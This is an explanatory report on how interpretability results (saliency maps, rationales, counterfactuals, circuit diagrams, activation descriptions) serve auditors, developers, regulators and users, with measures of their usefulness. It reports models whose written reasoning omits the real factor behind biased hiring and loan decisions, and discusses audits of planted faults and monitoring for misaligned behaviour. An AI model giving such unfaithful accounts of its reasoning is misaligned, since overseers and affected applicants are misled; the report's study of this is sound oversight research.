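# Choosing the format of interpretability results for auditors, developers, regulators and users of AI

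## Explanation formats and the overseers who use them

Interpretability research tries to find out why an AI model produced a particular output. An explanation format is the form in which a reader receives a finding, such as a display that colours the words that influenced the output, a written reason, or a diagram of steps inside the model. The reader may be an engineer, an auditor, a civil servant, a member of the public or another AI system. An overseer is any reader who must make a decision based on an explanation.

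A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer reworks these lists, and the last layer yields a probability for each possible next token of the output. An activation is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point in this computation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in the brain, which also carries information that observers cannot easily decode. An engineer with a copy of the model can record every activation and still not know why the model rejected a loan application.

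### Method, finding and format

Discussions of explanation often fail to distinguish between method, finding and format. The method is the procedure used on the model, such as deleting one word of the input at a time and noting how the output changes. The finding is what the procedure reveals, for instance that one word lowered an applicant's score more than any other. The format is how the finding is presented, such as a shaded word, a bar chart or a sentence.

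Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several families of methods that can all be used to highlight important words in a text. Some delete or mask words. Others compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. A third group fits a simple model that approximates the original model around a single input. Shapley methods use a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Two highlighted texts may therefore look similar but rest on different measurements, and they may disagree about the same word.

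One finding can also take many formats. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* (2026) describes a system that turns one set of causal facts into a graph, a compact direct text or a story with a fictional character. In its controlled experiment, half of the 240 participants answered six causal reasoning questions with the direct text and half with the story. Because both groups received the same facts, any difference between them could come only from the format. A comparison that changes both the method and the format cannot separate their effects.

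### The five formats

A saliency map marks the pixels or words that most influenced an output, usually by colour intensity. A rationale is a reason for the output that the model writes in ordinary language. Many models also write a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes the answer, and overseers often read it as a rationale. A counterfactual example is a slightly altered input that changes the model's output.

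A circuit diagram is a graph of features and the influences between them that led to an output. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a language or a profession. An activation description is free text that one model produces from another model's activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two methods for producing such descriptions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, one turning an activation into text and the other rebuilding the activation from that text. An activation oracle is a single model that answers questions about another model's activations.

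Readers could easily confuse rationales with activation descriptions because both are prose. A rationale is part of the model's own output, so whatever training shaped the output also shaped the rationale. An activation description is instead based on internal states that the output may never mention.

### The overseers and their decisions

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) treats everything from saliency scores to circuit-level attributions as information whose value depends on the decision it improves, so that value needs its own measures. Overseers make quite different decisions, under different conditions. The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

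| Overseer | Decision | Time | Skill | Usual access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to fix | Days or weeks | Expert in AI | Everything, including activations and training data |
| Auditor | Whether the model hides something | Days or weeks, often before a release date | Expert in AI | Everything for an internal team, often only outputs for an outside one |
| Regulator | Whether a company met a duty | Months, spread over many cases | Expert in law, with varying technical support | Documents, and whatever the law lets it demand |
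| User | Whether to accept an output | Seconds or minutes | Often no knowledge of AI | Their own inputs and the outputs |
| AI agent | What to test next and what to report | A fixed budget of steps and text | Reads long material quickly | Whatever tools its employer provides |

Auditors look mainly for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour aimed at something other than what the model's developers or users intend. Regulators ask a narrower question that depends on the legal duty at issue, such as a duty to explain a decision to the person it affects.

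The explanation formats an overseer can produce depend on their access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access to the model's outputs alone, grey-box access to some of its internals as well, and white-box access to all activations and weights. Outside auditors often have only black-box access, granted at the developer's discretion. This lets them collect rationales, search for counterfactual examples and build saliency maps by deleting words from the input. They cannot produce circuit diagrams or activation descriptions, and if the developer gives them one, they have to trust the developer's choice of what to include. Internal teams have the most access, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss.

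The reader's skill further limits the choice of format. According to Anthropic, trained researchers have to interpret attribution graphs (also called circuit diagrams) and the output of sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of active features. Most users lack that training. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) cites a division of readers into AI novices, data experts and AI experts, and lists conversation and plain language among the popular ways to reach novices. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) suggests that end users may want to know why the system did something and what it would do if circumstances changed. A rationale naturally answers the first question, and a counterfactual example the second.

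These needs can also conflict. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), regulators and auditors look for formality and accountability, while end users want simplicity and developers want efficiency. One person may belong to several of these groups. For example, a doctor who uses a diagnostic model may also sit on the committee that approves it. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), which drew on interviews with organisations, found that explanations of single predictions went mostly to engineers and data scientists checking models before release, and seldom to end users.

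AI agents are the newest readers of interpretability results. Such an agent is a language model that questions the model under investigation, calls interpretability methods as tools and writes a report. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looks for biases that researchers planted in models that answer clinical questions. It has 15 turns and may write 40,000 tokens, and each request to an interpretability tool uses two turns. If the agent needs several requests to make sense of a format, it has fewer turns left to question the model.

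### Faithfulness and plausibility

An overseer who has time, skill and access can still receive a convincing explanation that is wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers were confusing faithfulness, which is how far an explanation matches what actually caused the model's output, with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge gives legal weight to reasoning the model never used. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case, worse than an explanation the judge would have distrusted.

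The opposite combination exists too. A complete printout of a model's activations leaves nothing out, and it would persuade nobody of anything.

People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a saliency map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking maps, distrust the odd ones and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlighted words had played no part in the model's answers.

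Researchers therefore test faithfulness by intervening. If a map marks one word as decisive, they erase the word and see whether the output changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds that such a test needs a definite claim, which some formats provide much better than others. Deletion can test "This word mattered most", but "On balance the application was weak" gives a tester very little to change. In Jacovi and Goldberg's view, even an explanation that passes is faithful only to a degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information.

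Explanations in fluent prose are risky because, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued, the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound right over explanations that are right. Descriptions of activations have the same problem, even though they draw on the model's internals. Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) rewards text from which a second model can rebuild the activation, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that this does not explicitly reward faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) therefore argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

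### An invented example: the chess club

In a hypothetical case, an employer uses a language model to screen applications for a software developer job. One CV shows six years of programming work and, under "Interests", the line "captain, women's chess club". The model rejects the applicant.

The detail comes from a real case. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that an experimental Amazon system had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 13 language models pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was a man's or a woman's. The one model from 2023 favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the twelve later models,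 ten favoured women and two showed no gap. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries instead. The male version of a CV received a higher average salary in every combination of model and recruiter role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, though part of that gap came from stereotyped descriptions that the researchers had added along with the names and pronouns. The direction of bias evidently depends on the model and the output measured, so the invented model's bias against women does not represent the norm.

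On a saliency map of the rejected CV, "women's" appears in dark red, "chess" in pale pink and most other words in no colour. A recruiter can read the map at a glance. The dark red marks "women's" as influential but does not show whether the model treated the word as a sign of the applicant's sex.

The rationale reads, "The applicant has solid programming skills but has not led a software team, which this role requires." It sounds reasonable, and checking the CV would confirm that the applicant has never led a team.

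In the circuit diagram, arrows run from the word "women's" to a feature labelled "female-associated activities", then to one labelled "poor fit for technical work", and then to the output "reject". A thinner path leads from the employment history to the same output. Researchers labelled each feature after looking at what it responds to, so the labels may be wrong.

An activation description, taken at the end of the CV, might read: "Female applicant, student clubs, debating society; assessment turning negative." The CV mentions no debating society, so that detail is a confabulation, a false specific claim in a fluent explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually stay close to the theme of the text. For example, the explanation of a passage about a dynasty names a king the passage never mentions. An overseer can check the debating society against the CV, but the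 remark about the assessment, which is the part that matters, is much harder to check.

The counterfactual example shows two CVs side by side, identical except for one line, which reads "captain, chess club" in the second. The model selects the second applicant for an interview. The design follows a well-known experiment in which university staff judged identical applications for a laboratory job under the name John or Jennifer, and tended to favour John. Shukla (2025) uses this experiment to introduce counterfactuals in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*.

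Neither version of the CV shows any experience of leading a team, so that lack cannot fully explain the rejection. It may have contributed by bringing the application close enough to the threshold for one word to change the decision. A manager who read only the rationale would have accepted the rejection without learning that the word mattered. An auditor would still want more than one pair of CVs because, as Keita and colleagues note, a model's answer can also change after an edit with no demographic meaning, or when the same request is repeated. Replacing "women's" with "university" across many CVs would help to distinguish an effect of gender from the effect of any small edit.

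Rationales that leave out the deciding factor occur in real models too. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for them in seven models that decided on job applications, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. In its written reasoning, the same debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern in the rejection and an acceptable one in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped.

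Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a starker case in hiring. In a setting where the same model favoured Black and female candidates, they examined 63 CVs on which it changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's reasoning never acknowledged either factor. Karvonen and Marks suspect this is partly because a model can screen a CV without working through steps, so it can easily supply a respectable reason afterwards. They suggest that on problems that require step-by-step reasoning, the written steps may better reflect how the model reached its decision.

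## How to measure whether an explanation helps an overseer

A faithful explanation can still leave its reader no better at the job, because the reader may misunderstand it or already know what it contains. Researchers therefore test readers as well as explanations. The basic quantity is uplift, the improvement in an overseer's performance with an explanation compared with the same task without it:

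uplift = score with the explanation − score without it

The two conditions must differ only in the explanation. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) asked 300 people to predict either someone's income bracket or whether a defendant would reoffend. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction along with a rule that explained it. On the income task, both assisted groups did significantly better than people working alone, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Without the prediction-only group, the researchers could easily have credited the explanation with a benefit that came from the prediction.

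### Satisfaction ratings

The easiest test is to ask people how clear, useful or trustworthy an explanation seems. Their ratings can show that a display is too confusing for anyone to use, but otherwise they mostly measure plausibility. Alufaisan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which preference and trust did not predict performance.

Sun found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Reported reliance was higher among people who made more use of the AI's explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence. High reported reliance may therefore come from readers who checked very little.

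### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability is how well a reader can predict the model's behaviour on new or altered inputs after seeing an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) distinguishes two ways of testing it. In forward simulation, the reader sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. This is a weak test when the explanation reveals the output, as "the applicant has not led a software team" more or less does. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, the output and the explanation, and predicts the output for a different input.

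*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for starfish too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) scores explanations on two properties. An explanation is precise if the reader's predictions match what the model does, and general if it lets the reader predict the model's answers to many other inputs. An input counts as unsimulatable if the reader cannot infer any answer to it. The swimming rule is general, but it is imprecise if the model answers "no" for starfish.

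The result depends heavily on which inputs the tester changes. In the chess club example, someone who believed the rationale about team leadership would wrongly expect the model to reject the second CV too, so the test shows that the rationale is misleading. A tester who changed only the years of programming experience might not have noticed the problem.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the counterfactual test with 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain was 6 percentage points when the new question added background facts, but it disappeared or turned slightly negative for some sets of questions written by language models.

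Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the reader. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers raised these readers' prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. It is unclear how far these results apply to people. In the test with 28 participants, Hong and Roth found that a language model made the same yes/no prediction as the human only about 60% of the time, and that explanations helped language models far more than they helped people.

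An explanation may also improve predictions by giving information about the task rather than about the model. In their comparison of explanation types, Hong and Roth gave a predictor the chain of thought that one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote while answering a question about a passage. This improved predictions of that model's answers to other questions about the passage by 24.0 percentage points, and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit evidently came from information about the passage, which would help predict the answers of any competent model.

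Simulation is also hard to score when the output is free text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* gives the example of a model whose explanation is that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that the model's summary of an article on the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but cannot predict the wording. Even a reader who predicts a model's answers perfectly may not know whether they are right.

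### Deciding with advice that is sometimes wrong

Most users, and many professionals, need to decide whether to accept an AI's output. To test how well people make this decision, researchers give them cases with known answers, along with an AI's answer to each, and make sure some of the AI's answers are wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is wrongful override.

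over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

wrongful override rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

When there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one. A person's accuracy then follows from these two rates and the accuracy of the AI:

accuracy = AI accuracy × (1 − wrongful override rate) + (1 − AI accuracy) × (1 − over-reliance rate)

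Suppose that people make 100 such decisions and the AI is right in 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught, out of 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Right answers overridden, out of 80 | 8 | 2 |
| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 75% |
| Wrongful override rate | 10% | 2.5% |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 72 + 8 = 80 | 78 + 5 = 83 |

The uplift is 3 percentage points because people make six fewer wrongful overrides but catch three fewer errors. If a missed error is more than twice as harmful as a wrongful override, the explanations do more harm than good. That is plausible for an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour, but probably not for someone choosing a film. The uplift also depends on how often the AI is right. If the two rates stayed the same but the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time, the same explanations would lower accuracy.

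Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern among 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. The AI judged 75% of the cars correctly. One group saw only its overall verdict, and another also saw written explanations and separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. The second group was more accurate than the first (66.9% compared with 61.8%) but caught fewer of the AI's errors (35.4% compared with 43.8%). Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict.

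The experiment also varied the two additions separately. The separate verdicts significantly reduced the share of errors caught, from 41.9% to 35.8%. Written explanations reduced it from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the richer displays made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

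Agreement with the AI does not prove that the advice had any influence, since a person may have reached the same answer alone. Many experiments therefore ask for a first answer, then show the advice, then ask for a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 of them used such a procedure. It allows two further measures, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines case by case:

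relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

An explanation can improve one measure and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed only important features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Neither measure covers cases in which the person and the AI both start out wrong, so an explanation that exposed a shared mistake would not raise either score, even though an auditor might value it most.

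### Choosing between models and finding planted faults

Developers often have to choose which of two models to release. To test whether explanations help, researchers can show people explanations from both models and ask which model will do better on new data. They check the answers against results they have already measured on held-back cases. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. This test is useful where the usual accuracy figures mislead. For example, two hiring models might match past hiring decisions equally well even though only one relies on the word "women's". However, a correct choice does not show that the chosen model is fit for use, since both may be bad. Each pair also provides only one comparison, so researchers need many pairs to separate the effect of the explanations from the peculiarities of one pair.

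An auditor more often has a single model and must find out whether anything is wrong with it. Researchers can plant a fault in a model and count how many auditors find it, as in auditing games. Because they know the fault, they can mark each report as right or wrong, which is rarely possible with a model in ordinary use. They also need to include models without the fault, or an auditor who always reported it would always be right. Even a well-designed test may overstate how much an explanation helps, since a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and auditors who know they are being tested have good reason to suspect a fault.

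### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

A test may contain equal numbers of good and bad cases, whereas in real use bad cases may be very rare. Suppose that one transcript in 1,000 shows misaligned behaviour, and that an overseer with explanations flags 90% of the bad transcripts and 5% of the good ones. Among 100,000 transcripts, 100 are bad and the overseer flags 90 of them. The overseer also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or 1.8%. In general,

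share of alarms that are real = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of transcripts that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. In a test with equal numbers of good and bad transcripts, the same overseer would have been right about 95% of the alarms.

Better detection would barely help, because even if the overseer flagged every bad transcript, just under 2% of alarms would be real. For half of all alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. A study that reports only the share of planted faults found leaves out the false alarm rate, which matters most for monitoring a model in use.

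Explanations might be more useful in a second round of checks. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 5,085 alarms would need about 424 hours. If an explanation allowed the reviewer to clear 95% of the false alarms and keep all the real ones, about 340 alarms would remain, of which 90 (26%) would be real. A format for this second round needs to be quick to read and easy to check, and it must not lead the reviewer to dismiss real alarms.

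### The value of an explanation for a decision

An uplift of 3 points could be most of what any explanation could have achieved, or a small part of it. Guo and colleagues address this with a framework from decision theory. They first specify the unknown fact, the actions available and a score for each combination of the two. A doctor might not know whether a patient has a disease, for instance, and must decide whether to order a biopsy. The framework then compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how the available information relates to the unknown fact and always chooses the action with the best expected score. This gives three quantities:

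theoretical value = ideal score with the full input − ideal score with no information about the case

human-complementary value = ideal score with the full input − ideal score with only the decisions people made without the explanation

behavioural value = people's average score with the explanation − their average score without it

The theoretical value is the most anyone could gain by telling one case from another, and it is the same for every explanation format. If it is close to zero, researchers have little reason to test explanations on that task. To calculate the human-complementary value, the ideal decision-maker sees only people's decisions and uses all the information in them. The gap between its performance and the best achievable performance reflects information people have not yet used. The behavioural value is uplift, which researchers measure by randomly assigning people to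 see the explanation or not.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and the output does not help an ideal decision-maker, who already extracts everything relevant from both. It can help only readers who use that information imperfectly, as all people do. The proof does not cover an auditor who is unsure which of two models produced a text. Two models can produce the same text through different internal processes, so an explanation based on their activations could inform even an ideal auditor.

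The framework's main demonstration reanalyses an experiment from Lai and Tan (2018), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with help from a classifier that was right 87% of the time. They scored 51.1% alone, which is close to chance, and 61.9% when they saw the classifier's prediction. Adding two similar reviews to the prediction, one genuine and one deceptive, raised accuracy to 69.7%. Adding a heat map of the ten most heavily weighted words instead raised it to 72.5%. Lai and Tan also tested a heat map that highlighted random words. People followed the prediction 78.7% of the time with the real map and 73.4% with the random one.

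Guo and colleagues calculated the behavioural value of each addition as a gain in accuracy over the prediction alone:

| Explanation | Behavioural value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heat map | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The random map produced about 70% of the gain from the real one, although it contained no information about the classifier. This is probably because the classifier was much better at the task than the participants, so anything that made them follow it more often also made them more accurate. If the real map had been compared only with no map, all 10 points would have been attributed to its content. A random map is an easy control to add, and here it suggests that the choice of words contributed only about 3 points, with enough uncertainty that the true figure could be zero.

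The explanations could have helped more. Guo and colleagues estimate that the heat maps and examples alone carried 40% to 50% of the theoretical value. This estimate is less certain than the behavioural values because the original data did not include the explanations, and they had to recreate them from the published instructions.

The same analysis gave a very different result for an experiment in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Four kinds of explanation had behavioural values between −0.02 and 0.01. The explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already captured, and Guo and colleagues argue that their framework would have predicted the failure. They suggest collecting decisions from a small group without explanations, and then choosing the explanations that would add most to what the group already knew.

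In their last demonstration, a simple audit, they trained one model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, then asked a third language model, Qwen3-14B, to judge whether the toxic model had written a given text. The judge also received descriptions of one to five sparse autoencoder features. Three features contained nearly all the information that an ideal judge could use. Qwen3-14B's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but rose by 2 percentage points with three and 4 points with five, so it used only part of the information in the descriptions. A human auditor might use the same descriptions better or worse.

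## Saliency maps

A saliency map assigns a number to each pixel or word of an input and displays the numbers as colours. Researchers call these numbers attributions because they divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input. A map's usefulness depends on how well the numbers reflect the model and on what a reader can infer from a coloured region.

### How software computes a map

An image classifier might give a photograph a score for "husky". The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of that score, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. One backward calculation through the network gives the gradients for all pixels. The software often drops the plus and minus signs, rescales the numbers and gives the largest ones the strongest colour.

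Gradients can miss a feature that the score depends on when the input contains more than enough of it to reach the maximum score. Suppose a score equals the amount of some feature, up to a maximum of 1, and an input contains 2 units of the feature. Changing the feature slightly leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero, but removing the feature would lower the score to 0.

Integrated gradients, a method that avoids this problem, compares the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give a formula that amounts to the following for each pixel i:

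IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, b is the baseline, S is the score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, the software creates a series of images that fade from the baseline to the input, computes the gradient at each step and averages the results. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's values in the input and the baseline. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is how much the feature raised the score. The attributions always add up to the input's score minus the baseline's score.

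The same formula gives zero attribution to any pixel that matches the baseline, however much the model relies on it. With a black baseline, a completely black spot on a patient's skin would never be highlighted. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind depends on some choice like the baseline, and that a heat map means little unless its makers report those choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

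Grad-CAM works with regions instead of single pixels. A convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, turns a photograph into successive stacks of coarse grids, and each grid responds to a particular visual pattern. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the "husky" score with respect to every cell in the last stack, then weights each grid by its average gradient. It adds the weighted grids together, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the photograph, which produces smooth patches of colour. Guided backpropagation works with single pixels but sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, and its maps tend to show crisp outlines.

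For text, LIME makes many copies of the input with random words missing, records the model's score for each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. A word's weight in that sum becomes its colour. SHAP uses Shapley values, which average what a word adds over every order in which the words could arrive. Suppose that the hiring model from the chess club example gives these scores for rejection:

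| Words present | Rejection score |
|---|---|
| Neither "women's" nor "chess" | 0.40 |
| "chess" only | 0.45 |
| "women's" only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.75 |

The word "women's" contributes 0.20 if it is added first and 0.30 if it is added after "chess", so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The same calculation gives "chess" a value of 0.10. A full CV has too many combinations of words to try them all, so SHAP estimates the values from a sample.

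### What the colours leave out

The two words raise the score by 0.20 and 0.05 separately, but by 0.35 together. SHAP splits the extra 0.10 equally between them, so a reader of the map cannot tell that the words reinforce each other.

A more serious limitation is that a map shows where the evidence was but not how the model interpreted it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed around this limitation. Its 200 participants saw wiggly line charts that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Random wiggles of similar size hid that stretch, and a heat map marked it. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

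Participants who saw a perfectly placed map were right 69.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 scored at least 80%, while many others stayed near chance. Only 14 of the 51 could say that the AI looked for peaks and valleys. When the map overlapped with only 70% of the true stretch, average accuracy fell to 54.4% and nobody scored above 75%. Yet 40% of that group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who had the perfect map. The experiment had no group without a map, so the results don't establish whether the poorly placed maps were useless or misleading.

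Readers also cannot tell from a map which question it answers. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, note that fur texture may explain why a model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but have nothing to do with why it chose "dog" over "cat". Some maps mark evidence for things that are not in the image. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), standard methods highlight parts of a photograph of a horse and a dog as evidence for "sheep". A correction that removed such highlights helped 200 participants identify which class the model was focusing on.

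Most participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which dealt with fake reviews, disliked word highlights. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

### The sanity checks and what came after

A map can also look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and comparing the maps before and after. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned about huskies, so a map that reflects that learning should change completely.

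The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map whether or not the network had learned anything, and its output closely resembled that of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in any picture without using a model. With integrated gradients, the bird in one test photograph remained visible after many layers had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative attributions had changed completely. The bird's outline remained partly because the method multiplies gradients by the input.

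In another check, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and an analyst could easily have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

Later work showed that a method can fail the randomisation check for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that the original test images usually contained a single central object, which any reasonable map would highlight whether or not the network was trained. They therefore combined photographs of two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, into one image and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. Guided backpropagation now passed the check, highlighting only the espresso with the trained network and both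 objects with a random one.

A method can also pass the sanity check for bad reasons. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of pure noise do very well on it, because two random maps don't resemble each other. They also showed that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so if those lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When they covered the highlighted regions and measured how far the model's score fell, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient, the reverse of their ranking in the sanity check.

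Researchers still run the randomisation check, but more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one of the original similarity measures because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map seemed almost unchanged after randomisation, with a similarity of 0.963 out of 1, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped with its old position only about as much as chance would predict. An overseer can reasonably reject a method that highlights the same regions after the model changes, as long as the test images contain other regions it could highlight, but passing the check is weak evidence that a map is faithful.

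### Accepting or rejecting an image label

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested heat maps on 320 members of the public. Each participant saw a photograph, a classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the set of pixels that best supports the label. Others saw either a heat map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier, or the three training images with the same label that were most similar to the photograph. The photographs came from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 everyday categories, or from a set covering 120 dog breeds.

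| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

About two-thirds of the labels in this test were wrong, half of them because the researchers had subtly altered the photographs to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, higher than any group's score on dogs. On ImageNet, the three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly, so Grad-CAM, which uses information from the classifier, had no detectable advantage over a map made without it.

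The results look better when the researchers leave out the altered photographs and weight the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, accepting or rejecting labels automatically by confidence gave 80.8% accuracy. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people who saw heat maps reached up to 88.8%. But people who saw the map that ignored the classifier also beat the automatic rule by at least 6 points. Similarly, random highlights produced most of the gain in Lai and Tan's hotel review experiment. On dog photographs, people who saw heat maps did worse than the automatic rule, which scored 81.1%, while people who saw similar examples scored 82.9%.

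Machine learning researchers also did worse with saliency maps than with similar examples. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0% and the six who used similar examples averaged 76.7%, though these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that maps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong. Highlighting a bird does not help a user decide whether it is a lorikeet or a bee-eater, but showing pictures of lorikeets does.

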